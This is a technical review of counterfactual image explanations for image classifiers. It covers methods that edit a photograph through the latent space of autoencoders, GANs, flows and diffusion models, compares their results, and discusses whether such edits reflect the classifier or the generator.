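A saliency map can highlight the branch behind a bird, but it cannot show whether the classifier would assign a different label if the branch were thicker, greener or absent. Some researchers therefore want to explain a classification with a counterfactual image, a plausible variant of the photograph that the classifier labels differently. Comparing the two images shows where they differ and how. It can also show a change that has no particular location. If slightly darkening a photograph changes its label, every pixel has changed by a similar amount, and a map of the changes would be a uniform grey.

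Searching over pixels for the smallest change that alters a classifier's output finds an adversarial example. Even when Elliott and colleagues added a penalty on activations, people could not see the changes. The alternative is to search the latent space of a generative model, which limits the candidates to images the model can generate.

### How the decoder filters the gradient

An encoder E turns the image x into a short list of numbers, z = E(x), and a decoder D turns z back into an image close to x. The classifier f scores the decoded image, so the score f(D(z)) depends on z. To raise it, one repeatedly takes a small step of size η,

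z ← z + η ∇_z f(D(z))

and decodes the final z to get the edited image.

This is an ordinary adversarial search with z in place of the pixels. What makes it different is the chain rule:

∇_z f(D(z)) = Jᵀ ∇ₓ f

Here ∇ₓ f is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and J is a table of the decoder's derivatives, with one column for each latent coordinate. A column records how every pixel changes when that coordinate increases slightly. For each coordinate, the formula multiplies this pattern of change by the pixel gradient and adds up the products. Any part of the pixel gradient that is perpendicular to all the columns adds up to zero, so it drops out. The step changes the image by about

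η J Jᵀ ∇ₓ f

which is a weighted sum of the columns. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. If the decoder has 512 latent coordinates, at least 196,096 independent directions are out of reach of a small step.

For example, suppose that images have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and that all real images lie on the line x₂ = 0. The classifier's score is x₁ + 10x₂, and its answer changes when the score crosses 0. The image (−1, 0) has a score of −1. The shortest pixel change that brings the score to 0 follows the gradient (1, 10), adding about 0.01 to x₁ and 0.099 to x₂. This change is about 0.1 long and almost wholly in x₂. A decoder that has learned the line has one latent coordinate z, with D(z) = (z, 0) and J = (1, 0)ᵀ. The latent gradient is 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1, so the weight of 10 on x₂ has no effect. The latent edit raises x₁ by 1, a change about ten times as long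 as the pixel change and much easier to see.

Every real image has x₂ = 0, so the latent edit shows which real image would have got a different label. The pixel change instead measures how easily an attacker could alter the score.

The formula also shows that the generator influences the edit. Each latent coordinate's column of J enters J Jᵀ twice as a factor, so if one coordinate changes the image twice as strongly as another, the step weights its pattern four times as heavily. The next section discusses whether the result explains the classifier or the generator.

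### Animated X-rays

The simplest suitable model is an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce images from a short code. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, trained one on four collections of chest X-rays and used it to explain three existing classifiers built on the network DenseNet121. Their method, latent shift, computes the latent gradient once and moves along it in a straight line:

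z_λ = z + λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z

Decoding z_λ over a range of λ gives the frames of a short animation. A positive λ exaggerates the signs of a disease and a negative λ removes them. Cohen and colleagues found that removing the signs made the disease easiest to see, so most of each animation shows the prediction falling. They describe their aim as "the exact opposite of an adversarial attack".

The length of the code determines how well this works. With a long code, the animation showed spotty changes around the heart that did not clearly relate to the disease. With a shorter code, the heart itself grew or shrank, and when the code was too short, the ribs disappeared. This would be expected from the chain rule, since each extra coordinate adds another pattern that the gradient can include. Cohen and colleagues settled on a code of 4,608 numbers.

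For comparison with saliency maps, each latent shift animation was converted into a map of the largest absolute change at each pixel. These maps were smooth without any blurring, and they overlapped with outlines drawn by experts about as well as gradient maps did. For an enlarged heart and one of the classifiers, the overlap was 0.33, compared with 0.35 for the plain gradient, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Longer latent codes gave better overlap but worse animations, so overlap is a poor guide to the quality of the edit. The conversion also discards the direction of each change. A bright band around the heart looks the same whether the heart has grown or shrunk, even though this disease is defined by the heart's size.

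For a collapsed lung, no method's overlap exceeded 0.03, although the same classifier ranked an X-ray with the condition above one without it 78% of the time. Cohen and colleagues thought the classifier might be using the wrong features, or the outlines might be wrong. One of two radiologists who watched the animations thought the classifier was looking at the chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. If so, the classifier was relying on something that accompanies the condition, like the ruler beside a suspicious mole, rather than on the condition itself.

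The radiologists also rated their confidence in 240 of the classifier's positive predictions, half of them false, on a scale from 1 to 5. The animations raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 on average compared with three kinds of gradient map. Their confidence in false predictions rose by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Ideally it would have fallen, so the animations did not help the radiologists notice when the classifier was wrong.

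### Asking why not another class

With more than two classes, raising one score is not always enough, because the edited image may end up in a class that nobody asked about. Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, therefore ask why the classifier chose class A instead of class B. They look for the nearest latent point at which it cannot decide between the two:

minimise ‖z − z₀‖²

subject to log p(A) = log p(B), with both at least ε above the log-probability of every other class

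Here z₀ is the latent code of the original image. A decoded image never matches the original exactly, so the method adds the difference to every image in the search. The search cannot alter this difference, so it cannot turn it into an adversarial pattern. The explanation is the difference between the original and the final image. One colour marks what would have to be added for B, and another marks what would have to be removed.

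Feghahati and colleagues tried two kinds of generator on MNIST, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a variational autoencoder. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Training a variational autoencoder makes the latent space smooth, so that points between two images also decode to plausible images. With both generators, the explanation for why a digit was a 4 and not a 9 was the gap at the top. They also tested an earlier method, xGEMs, which lacks the condition on the other classes, and found that its search usually stopped at an image that the classifier labelled as a third digit.

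They also trained a classifier on digits in which every 8 had a small grey square in the top left corner. The classifier recognised only 5% of 8s without the square. When used to explain why the classifier did not label another digit as an 8, the method drew the square, which was possible only because its generator could produce one.

Feghahati and colleagues also tested their method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with an autoencoder as the generator. A VGG16 network had learned to distinguish blonde women, dark-haired women and dark-haired men with 95% accuracy. The edits that turned a dark-haired woman into a blonde one changed her eyes more than her hair. Their method suggested lighter eyes, whereas xGEMs suggested darker ones. A saliency map would have highlighted the eyes in both cases. To settle which was right, they brightened the eyes in a photograph directly, and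 the probability of "blonde" rose, as their method had predicted.

Their conclusion that the network had learned eye colour instead of hair colour is too strong. In their plots, the probability of "dark-haired woman" stays between about 0.91 and 0.94 as the brightness of the eyes rises from its original level to the maximum. Eye colour clearly affected the score, but changing it alone did not come close to changing the predicted class.

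StylEx, which Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), separates such influences. It uses StyleGAN2, a GAN whose intermediate latent space, StyleSpace, has single coordinates that tend to control single properties of the image. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) describes how StylEx changes these coordinates one at a time to find out which properties they control. A person can then examine each property separately instead of disentangling one edit that changes the eyes, hair and skin together. However, StylEx trains its generator for a particular classifier, so a new classifier needs a new generator.

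### From edits to importance scores

Goldwasser and Hooker wanted a method that works with any generator without modifying it. Most searches for counterfactual images minimise a sum of two terms, one for the classifier's output and one for the distance from the original image. The relative weight of the terms is hard to choose, as it was for masks, and the distance measure excludes some explanations in advance. For instance, a penalty on the number of changed pixels would rule out a change in lighting.

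The Counterfactual Attacks method has no distance term. It encodes the image, repeats the latent gradient step given above until the score reaches a target y′, and decodes the result. To lower the score, it steps in the opposite direction. Any result the search returns has the target score, which a weighted sum of two terms does not guarantee. The edit stays fairly close to the original only because the search starts there and stops as soon as it reaches the target. The intermediate images show the gradual change.

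On MNIST, the generator was a variational autoencoder that reduces each image's 784 pixels to 64 numbers. Goldwasser and Hooker trained the classifier for only one pass through the data, to an accuracy of 97%, so that it would make enough mistakes to study. The classifier labelled one 6 as a 0, and the edit corrected this by lengthening the top-left stroke. To turn a 4 into a 9, the edit curled and extended the left prong. To turn a 0 into an 8, it squeezed the middle and added a bar, whereas a saliency map could only have highlighted the middle.

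The CelebA experiment used StyleGAN3, trained on the photographs, and four small networks trained to predict whether the dataset labelled a person as smiling, young, male or attractive. The networks were 80% to 91% accurate. Each edit raised a network's predicted probability to 0.75 if it was below 0.5, and lowered it to 0.25 otherwise. Some edits were obvious, while others changed a smile only slightly.

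Someone who wants to understand a classifier's general behaviour would have to look at hundreds of such pairs. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore turn each edit into a list of numbers. CelebA has labels for attributes such as lipstick, glasses and wavy hair. For each attribute a, they train a model g_a that predicts it from an image. The attribute's importance is the change in this prediction:

φ_a(x, x′) = (g_a(x′) − g_a(x)) / (range of a)

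For a yes-or-no attribute, the range is 1. If the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when a face changes from "female" to "male", lipstick gets a score of −0.7.

Adding up these scores over many images needs some care, because some edits raise the classifier's score and others lower it. Suppose that an edit towards "young" raises lipstick by 0.6 and an edit of another face away from "young" lowers it by 0.6. The plain sum is 0, although lipstick changed in both cases. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore multiply each score by a sign:

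ψ_a = Σᵢ φ_a(xᵢ, xᵢ′) · sᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if the original score was below 0.5, and −1 otherwise. In the example the sum is now 1.2, and its positive sign shows that lipstick goes with "young". Absolute values would also give 1.2 but would lose the direction.

Training a separate deep network for each attribute would take a lot of computation. Earlier work on editing faces had found that simple linear models can predict such attributes from the latent space of a GAN, so Goldwasser and Hooker fitted a logistic regression for each attribute to the latent codes of 10,000 photographs. Any method for making counterfactual images can use the regression scores, but a method that has already encoded the images needs very little extra computation to get them.

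Across 100 edits per classifier, the attributes associated with "young", "attractive" and "female" included make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows. "Young" was also associated with bushy eyebrows, "attractive" with a slender nose and "male" with facial hair. These results are plausible, but they can't be checked, because nobody knows what the classifiers really used. Goldwasser and Hooker aimed for a method that is easy to implement, so they did not compare their edits with those of many other methods.

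They describe two failures. StyleGAN3 could not reproduce every photograph, and some faces had different eyes, hair or profiles before any editing. In another case, the edit shortened a person's hair, but the scores did not include this change because CelebA has no label for hair length. The closest label, wavy hair, probably appears so often for this classifier because it stands in for length. The scores would also miss an adversarial artefact, because nobody has labelled photographs for a texture that people cannot see. Even if the generator could produce such a texture and the classifier relied on it, the scores would attribute the change to labelled features such as lipstick or eyebrows.

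### Generators that can build any image

An autoencoder or GAN with a short code blurs or alters some images when reconstructing them. A normalizing flow is an invertible network whose latent space has as many coordinates as the image has numbers, so it reconstructs every image exactly. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) searches this space. A diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 method as a theoretically grounded member of the family of methods that change the latent code until the classifier gives the target answer.

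Editing in a flow's latent space should prevent adversarial examples because the flow shrinks changes in unlikely directions. A flow trained on photographs does this because it has to map a wide range of ordinary latent codes to the narrow range of patterns that photographs contain. No part of the pixel gradient drops out, since a flow can decode any arrangement of pixels.

If the images in the two-pixel example lie close to the line x₂ = 0 instead of exactly on it, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in x₂, a suitable flow is D(z) = (z₁, 0.01z₂). The pixel gradient is still (1, 10), but multiplying it by J Jᵀ gives (1, 0.001). To raise the score by 1, the latent edit moves x₁ by 0.99 and x₂ by 0.001, which is almost the same result as with the decoder that could not change x₂.

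This protection is weaker when the classifier gives a faint pattern a large weight. If the weight on x₂ were 100 instead of 10, the latent edit would move x₁ by 0.5 and x₂ by 0.005, and each would account for half of the change in score. The edited image would be plausible, because x₂ moves by only half a standard deviation, but nobody would see the change in x₂. A latent edit therefore suppresses a faint pattern only to the extent that the pattern is rare in real images. If the pattern varies with the class, as Ilyas and colleagues found some do, a good enough generator will reproduce it and the search may use it.

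### Diffusion models

Diffusion models produce more realistic images than the older generators. They learn to remove noise from images, and can generate a new one by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. To edit a photograph, diffusion-based methods add enough noise to blur its details, then remove the noise while using the classifier's gradient to steer each step towards the target class. In many of these methods the noisy image is as large as the original, so the edit takes place in image space instead of a compact latent space. Removing the noise protects against adversarial patterns because it tends to erase whatever does not look natural.

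DiME (2022), an early method of this kind, is slow and often changes the whole picture. ACE (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) combines an adversarial search with a diffusion model that keeps the result plausible, then uses the pixel differences between the original image and the result to confine the edit to certain regions.

Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, keep DiME's generator and objective but update the region at every step. They add noise up to step 60 of 200, then work back to a clean image. The loss that guides them has three terms:

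λ_c · L_class + λ_p · L_perc + λ₁ · L₁

L_class is the classifier's error for the target class, L_perc measures how much the overall appearance differs from the original, and L₁ is the difference between the pixels. The method allows changes only where the gradient of the classifier's error is largest, for example in the top 5% of pixels when editing a smile. Everywhere else, it restores the original with the right amount of noise. It is more than 30 times as fast as DiME because it estimates the finished image directly at each step, whereas DiME runs the whole remaining process to obtain it.

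Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, a paper that shares most of its authors with MaskDiME, move the edit back into a compact latent space. They use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocity v that carries a noisy code towards that of a real image. The classifier contributes a force u towards the target class. If u points partly against v, adding it in full can push the code away from natural images, while removing the opposing part can leave the classifier's answer unchanged. CLEAR weakens the opposing part in proportion to the conflict:

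û = u⊥ + (1 − β) u∥, with β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1

u∥ is the part of the force along the line of v, and u⊥ is the rest. If v points along the first axis and u = (−0.28, 0.96), the cosine is −0.28 and β is 0.56. The opposing part shrinks from −0.28 to −0.12, and the rest of the force stays the same. The method also uses Grad-CAM to choose an editable region, and finally pastes the original pixels back everywhere else.

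The table gives results from the MaskDiME and CLEAR papers. On CelebA-HQ, a sharper version of CelebA, the edits add or remove smiles, and the classifier is a DenseNet-121. On ImageNet, the edits turn sorrel horses into zebras or zebras into sorrel horses, and the classifier is a ResNet-50. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of edited and real images, and lower is better. The flip rate is the share of edits that change the classifier's prediction as intended. RCSB is another image-space method that edits within a fixed region.

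| Method | Smile: FID | Smile: flip rate | Horse and zebra: FID | Horse and zebra: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 97.0% | 222.9 | 0.0% |
| ACE (ℓ1 version) | 3.21 | 95.0% | 84.5 | 47.0% |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 98.9% | 8.0 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 99.4% | 32.5 | 99.7% |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 99.6% | 24.3 | 99.9% |

CLEAR is also 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME. DiME and ACE changed nearly all the classifier's answers on smiles but did badly on horses and zebras, where the edit has to change the whole animal's coat. RCSB had the lowest FID on horses and zebras, although MaskDiME and CLEAR changed more answers. A map cannot convey a property such as stripes. A map for "zebra" could at best cover the horse, while the edited image shows that the classifier's answer depends on stripes there.

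The FID values should be read with caution because a method that copies most of its pixels from a real photograph will get a low FID almost regardless of what it does in the rest, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Restricting the edited region lowers FID considerably. Without any mask, MaskDiME changed every answer on CelebA smiles, but its FID was 15.94. A fixed mask reduced this to 4.21 and the adaptive one to 0.71. In CLEAR, adding the classifier's force in full gave an FID of 4.47 on the smile task, removing the opposing part gave 3.66, and weakening it gave 2.18. But removing the opposing part also reduced the flip rate to 95.6%.

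Both methods use saliency maps to choose where to edit, although the edited image was supposed to improve on the same kinds of map. MaskDiME uses the plain gradient of the classifier's error, slightly thickened. Guo and colleagues say that noise in this gradient may misplace the mask on datasets with many classes, such as ImageNet. If the classifier responds to something outside the mask, the edit cannot show it.

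### Testing edits on a copy of the classifier

A flip rate of nearly 100% does not show that the edits are free of adversarial patterns, because adversarial examples also reach that rate. Bender and Morik (2026) use a stricter measure, the non-adversarial flip rate, in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*. They train another network from scratch to imitate the classifier, and count an edit only if both networks give the target answer. A pattern that exploits the original classifier's particular weights should not fool the copy.

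Bender and Morik tested several methods on a ResNet-18 that had learned to recognise blond hair from photographs in which hair colour and gender nearly always went together. The share of edits that passed was 20.0% for DiME, 12.0% for FastDiME, a faster version of DiME, and 26.5% for ACE. Their own method, DiDAE, reached 42.0%, and SCE, an earlier method that Bender helped to develop, reached 92.0%. On artificial pictures of a grey square, where the background brightness misled the classifier, none of ACE's edits passed and the best method, SCE, reached 36.0%.

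These figures suggest that a diffusion model does not reliably keep adversarial patterns out when the search follows the classifier's gradient. They do not show how many of the failures were adversarial, since an edit also fails if it never changed the original classifier's prediction or if the copy is a poor imitation. SCE may have an advantage because it also distils the classifier into another network, which smooths the gradient. Faint patterns transfer between networks when they really predict the class, so an edit that people cannot see could still pass the test by changing both networks' predictions.

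### Edits without the classifier's gradient

One way to avoid the weaknesses of the classifier's gradient is to stop using it. DiDAE starts from a large pretrained network such as CLIP, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It fits a linear stand-in for the classifier, with weights w, to these embeddings. It then moves the embedding z along one chosen direction v, such as one associated with hair colour, until the stand-in's score has the same size but the opposite sign:

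δ = −2 (w · z) / (w · v) × v

A diffusion model turns the new embedding z + δ into an image. Because DiDAE uses one formula instead of a search, it makes about 12 edits per second on CelebA, while ACE takes more than a minute per edit. DiDAE can also make a separate edit for every direction, so a person can see hair and make-up change independently.

The formula works badly for directions that hardly affect the stand-in, because it requires long moves along them. If w · z is 1 and v has length 1, the move has length 2 when w · v = 1, but length 200 when w · v = 0.01. Bender and Morik suspect that some of their edits leave the range in which the decoder produces good images, which would help to explain why SCE scored higher. The stand-in also only approximates the classifier, so an edit that reverses the stand-in's prediction may leave the classifier's prediction unchanged.

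LeapFactual uses neither a gradient nor a stand-in, so it can explain any system that assigns labels, including a person. Cao and colleagues treat a latent code as a mixture of information about the class, such as which digit an image shows, and everything else, such as the handwriting. They train a flow-matching network to carry random noise z₀ to the latent codes z₁ of images that the classifier has assigned to class c. On average over random times t, it minimises

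‖v(t, z, c) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

where z lies near the point a fraction t of the way from z₀ to z₁. Since the network receives the class separately, the noise need not contain it.

To edit an image, the method runs the flow backwards with the current class, which removes the information about that class, and then forwards with the target class. Cao and colleagues call this pair of movements a leap. They illustrate it with points in a square, where each point is the sum of a class centre and an offset. An ideal leap changes the class centre from (−0.25, −0.25) to (0.25, 0.25) and keeps the offset of (0.1, 0), so the point (−0.15, −0.25) moves to (0.35, 0.25). In practice, they take many partial leaps and stop replacing information when the classifier gives the target answer.

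Cao and colleagues compared LeapFactual with a gradient search that used the same variational autoencoder, on a version of MNIST with measurements of each digit's shape. The classifier gave the target answer for 98.7% of LeapFactual's edits and 82.8% of those from the gradient search. LeapFactual changed the digit's area by 17% on average, and the gradient search changed it by 25%. Cao and colleagues attribute the gradient search's failures to vanishing gradients. When the classifier is very confident, its output hardly responds to small changes, so the search gets stuck before it reaches the target class.

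They also edited 1,024 by 1,024 pixel faces from StyleGAN3, using CLIP's choice between "face" and "smiling face" in place of a human judge. CLIP gave the target answer in 70.6% of cases after five leaps and 99.3% after twenty, though the edited faces also became less similar to the originals.

Cao and colleagues point out that an edit that stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes may not look like the target class. For example, an image that has only just become classified as a 6 may lack the features of a real 6. They therefore propose a version that continues past this point and adds more of the target class's features. They tested both versions on photographs of galaxies. A classifier trained on a fifth of the data had an accuracy of 81.1%. Adding the ordinary edits to its training data, labelled as the target class, reduced this to 79.7%, while adding the extended edits raised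 it to 82.4%.

This is evidence that the extended edits look more like real galaxies of the target class, which makes them better training examples but not better explanations of the classifier. The ordinary edit of a round galaxy shows how small a change makes this classifier classify it as cigar-shaped, even if an astronomer would still call it round. The extended edit adds features of cigar-shaped galaxies that weren't needed to change the classifier's answer.

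## Whether a latent edit explains the classifier or the generator

The extra features in LeapFactual's extended galaxy edits came from what the generator had learned about galaxies, and the same may be true of features in any latent edit. The classifier's gradient directs the search, but the generator determines which images lie in that direction, and it learned this from its own training photographs. An edit to a face may therefore show how hair or make-up varies in those photographs instead of what the classifier uses.

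### Features that change together

Suppose a decoder with a single latent coordinate has learned that people with lighter hair tend to wear more make-up. Raising the coordinate by 1 lightens the hair by 1 unit and adds 0.8 units of make-up. One classifier's score depends only on hair and another's only on make-up. To raise the hair classifier's score by 1, an edit lightens the hair by 1 unit and adds 0.8 units of make-up. To raise the make-up classifier's score by 1, an edit lightens the hair by 1.25 units and adds 1 unit of make-up. Both edits change hair and make-up in the same ratio, so nobody could tell from them that the classifiers use different features.

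Edits of real faces can be ambiguous in the same way. *Clarity* (Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues, 2022) used REVISE, an earlier latent search method, to explain hair-colour classifiers. Besides changing the hair, REVISE sometimes changed the person's face or gender, or added make-up. The generator may have linked these features to hair colour, or the classifiers may have used gender to predict it.

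One remedy is to edit a single feature at a time, as DiDAE does. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) presents an extended version. When the training images have attribute labels, it searches for directions in the embedding that follow the labels and are at right angles to each other. In the example above, the hair edit would then affect only the hair classifier, and the make-up edit only the other one.

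This works only if the decoder can draw lighter hair without adding make-up. Some generators cannot separate attributes that nearly always occur together. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) found this with C-VCE, their method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. C-VCE adds a layer of named attributes, such as "smiling" and "beard", to the middle of a diffusion network. To add a smile, a user sets "smiling" to 1, and the network uses that setting as it removes noise from the image. A classifier's gradient determines which region may change.

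When smiles were edited in CelebA images, an external classifier recognised the new attribute in 97.9% of C-VCE's edits and 99.8% of L-DVCE's. L-DVCE is an existing method that follows a classifier's gradient in latent space. C-VCE changed the pixels about 31% less and avoided the glowing teeth that L-DVCE sometimes produced. Both methods were also used to add beards to women, although bearded women are rare in CelebA. L-DVCE succeeded in 74.8% of cases, often with visible artefacts, and C-VCE in 1.3%.

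This is a drawback for explaining a classifier, though Oueslati and colleagues count it as an advantage because C-VCE respects the correlations in its training data. C-VCE can hardly produce the image needed to test whether the classifier recognises a beard on a woman's face, so its near-zero success rate reflects CelebA more than the classifier. It is also doubtful how much C-VCE's other edits explain the classifier, whose gradient affects only where the network draws. The attribute setting determines what the network draws, so two classifiers with different reasons for their predictions could get almost the same smile.

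### What the generator leaves out

An autoencoder learns to reproduce pixels, so it keeps whatever accounts for most of the variation in pixel values, which may not be what the classifier uses. Cohen and colleagues warn that the autoencoder's latent representation limits their method for chest X-rays.

A variation on the earlier two-pixel example shows how serious this can be. The score is still x₁ + 10x₂, but x₂ now varies too, independently of x₁, with a standard deviation of 0.2 compared with 1 for x₁. An autoencoder with one latent coordinate will keep x₁, because losing it would cause 25 times as much squared error as losing x₂. Yet x₂ accounts for 80% of the variance in the score.

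Take the image (−1, 0.3), which has a score of 2. The autoencoder reconstructs it as (−1, 0), which has a score of −1, so the classifier's answer has changed before any editing. If the search then lowers x₁ to −1.5, the final score is −1.5. The total change has two parts:

f(D(z′)) − f(x) = [f(D(z′)) − f(D(z))] + [f(D(z)) − f(x)]

Here z is the latent code of the original image x, and z′ is the edited code. The first bracket is the effect of the edit, −0.5, and the second is the effect of reconstruction, −3. Someone who compared only the original image with the final one would attribute the whole fall of 3.5 to the edit.

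Adding the missing part back to every image, as Feghahati and colleagues do, also hides the loss. The reconstruction is then exact, but x₂ stays at 0.3 throughout the search, so the search has to lower x₁ from −1 to −3 to bring the score down to 0. This edit suggests that the classifier's answer depended on x₁, although the score was positive only because of x₂.

Exact reconstruction with a diffusion model has a similar limitation. Bender and colleagues compare two ways of recovering the noise from which a diffusion model would generate a given photograph. DDIM inversion runs the process backwards in deterministic steps, which smooths the image and loses high-frequency detail. Edit-friendly DDPM inversion also stores the noise needed at each step and replays it during decoding, which reconstructs the unedited image exactly. They use this version for all their numerical results. The stored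 noise preserves pose, layout and texture that the embedding does not record, but DiDAE edits only the embedding. If the classifier relies on a texture that exists only in the stored noise, the explanation will always reproduce that texture unchanged.

The difference maps in *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* compare the edited image with the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the photograph, which isolates the effect of the edit. To see what the autoencoder removed, a viewer also needs the difference between the photograph and its reconstruction.

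### Adversarial examples on the image manifold

Even a perfect generator would not rule out adversarial edits. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image x̃ that really belongs to class y, although the classifier assigns it to another class:

f(x̃) ≠ y, while p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

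In this formula, f(x̃) is the classifier's answer and p is the true probability of a class for images like this one.

To study such examples, they generated pictures of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations, scaling and shearing. Because they programmed these transformations themselves, they knew exactly which images were possible. Ordinary adversarial examples were not among the possible images, and the possible image nearest to each one was almost always the original letter. An ordinary adversarial change therefore leaves the manifold of possible images almost at a right angle, which is the kind of change a latent search suppresses.

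They then searched for a small change ζ to the latent code that increases the classifier's error L:

maximise L(f(D(z + ζ)), y), with every entry of ζ between −0.3 and 0.3

For handwritten characters and clothing, where they did not know the manifold, they trained a separate generator for each class. A generator trained only on 8s should keep producing 8s, however the classifier labels them. The search was harder than an ordinary adversarial search, but it succeeded. The changes it found were visible and easy to describe, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

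In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, classifiers trained on more pictures made fewer mistakes on normal test pictures, and the latent search fooled them less often. But more training pictures barely changed how often ordinary adversarial examples fooled them. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples, which the latent search finds, are simply mistakes on the kind of data the classifier is meant to handle.

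Latent edits are much more useful as explanations than adversarial pixel patterns. If removing the collar makes a classifier stop recognising a pullover, the classifier will probably also fail on real pullovers without collars. The edit explains the classifier correctly, but a viewer may wrongly assume that the edited picture shows the class the classifier now gives it. Most generators for counterfactual images cover all classes at once, so checking whether the edit has changed the class requires a person or another independent source of labels.

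With a weaker generator, the edited image may not even be plausible. Stutz and colleagues found that most of their on-manifold examples for faces weren't very realistic. In an example from the *Clarity* paper, REVISE was supposed to turn a handwritten 5 into a 1. Although the classifier had been adversarially trained, it gave a probability of at least 0.99 for "1" to an image that did not look like any digit.

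Theobald and colleagues offer an explanation for this. In pixel space, a large gap filled with meaningless images separates the 5s from the 1s, and a classifier trained on pixels can put its boundary almost anywhere in that gap. A variational autoencoder compresses the gap into a thin layer of its latent space because none of its training images come from there. A short step takes the search into this layer, where the classifier's probability for the digit 1 may jump to nearly 100%. The search then stops before it reaches a real 1.

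As the latent code moved in a straight line from one digit to another, the probabilities from classifiers trained on pixels jumped abruptly, and some rose and fell several times. Averaging the errors of 50 such classifiers hardly improved REVISE's pictures, because the jumps occupied such a small part of the latent space that averaging could do little to smooth them.

### Training the classifier on the latent space

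Theobald and colleagues' method, Clarity, therefore trains the classifiers directly on the latent codes. It encodes each image as 16 numbers and averages the errors of several small networks that classify these numbers. To edit an image, Clarity changes the 16 numbers until the networks' average probability for the target class is high enough, and the decoder then converts them into an image. The probabilities change more gradually along the path between two digits, and the edited digits in the paper look more like their target classes.

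Training the classifier on latent codes removes much of the mismatch between classifier and generator. The classifier cannot use a texture that the encoder discards, and errors in the decoder's reconstruction cannot change its score because it never receives the reconstruction. But on MNIST the latent classifiers were 96% accurate, compared with about 99% for classifiers trained on pixels, so they made about four times as many mistakes.

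Theobald and colleagues acknowledge that Clarity cannot be used to inspect an existing classifier. Like adversarial training, it provides a clearer explanation of a different classifier. This also complicates their comparison on faces, where Clarity's edits could stay closer to the original person than REVISE's. The two methods explained different classifiers, so REVISE may have changed a person's gender because its classifier used gender.

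Clarity still depends on the generator, because the latent codes determine what the classifier can learn. Theobald and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately train a biased generator, which would also bias the classifier built on it. The explanations would show little sign of this bias, because the same generator produces them.

### Editing pixels or latent codes

The objection to latent edits would matter less if direct pixel edits worked equally well. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* compares the two methods on 100 photographs of zebras and sorrel horses, each edited to make the classifier predict the other animal. The latent method uses an autoencoder without a diffusion model.

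The best mask comes from a trial edit, in which the method changes the latent code freely for up to 25 steps and adds up the gradients. The method then smooths the result, discards low values, and repeats the edit within the remaining region. The table compares this mask with one based on Integrated Gradients and with no mask. COUT copies the edited pixels into the photograph, starting with the most changed, and averages the difference between the target class's probability and the original class's as it goes. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

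| What is edited | Mask | FID (lower is better) | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None | 82.7 | 0.51 | 99% |
| Pixels | Integrated Gradients | 26.8 | 0.07 | 95% |
| Latent code | None | 70.1 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Latent code | Integrated Gradients | 60.2 | 0.53 | 100% |
| Latent code | Summed latent gradients | 48.6 | 0.81 | 99% |

The masked pixel edits have the best FID and by far the worst COUT. They change the photographs so little that the edited images remain statistically close to real photographs, yet they change 95% of the classifier's answers. The low COUT means that the most strongly altered pixels have little effect by themselves, which suggests that many small changes act together, as in an adversarial example. With the same mask, latent edits have a COUT of 0.53.

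Latent editing without a mask improved COUT only from 0.51 to 0.56. Restricting the edit to a well-chosen region raised it to 0.81, so the autoencoder alone was not enough to produce good edits. The result still helps to answer the objection about generators. An autoencoder that only compresses images is not given a target class, so if stripes appear on a horse, the change toward zebra must have come from the classifier's gradient.

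### Help from a second model

The source of the stripes is harder to identify when another model also guides the edit. In 2022 Augustin and colleagues introduced DVCE, a diffusion method that uses an adversarially trained classifier alongside the one it explains. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes how DVCE combines the two. DVCE compares the directions of the classifiers' gradients and, if the angle between them is too large, brings them closer together. When the directions differ greatly, the adversarially trained classifier's gradient largely determines the edit.

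This makes the changes easier to see, but they may matter mainly to the robust classifier. Suppose the classifier under study recognises zebras by a faint texture and responds only weakly to stripes, while the robust one relies on stripes. An edit that adds strong enough stripes could change both classifiers' predictions without showing the texture.

Luu and colleagues leave out the robust classifier. Their method, ECED, uses an activation-based saliency map for the original class to choose which part of the image to edit. It then searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, and sets the classifier's gradient to zero outside the chosen region. The remaining gradient entries, if there are any, still give a direction that reduces the error, but the search takes more steps. They expect the extra steps to produce larger and more meaningful changes within the region.

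For horses and zebras, ECED changed 98.5% of a ResNet50's predictions, with an FID of 63.1. In the same test, DVCE changed 83.0% of a Swin transformer's predictions, with an FID of 124.9. The comparison isn't quite fair because the classifiers were different.

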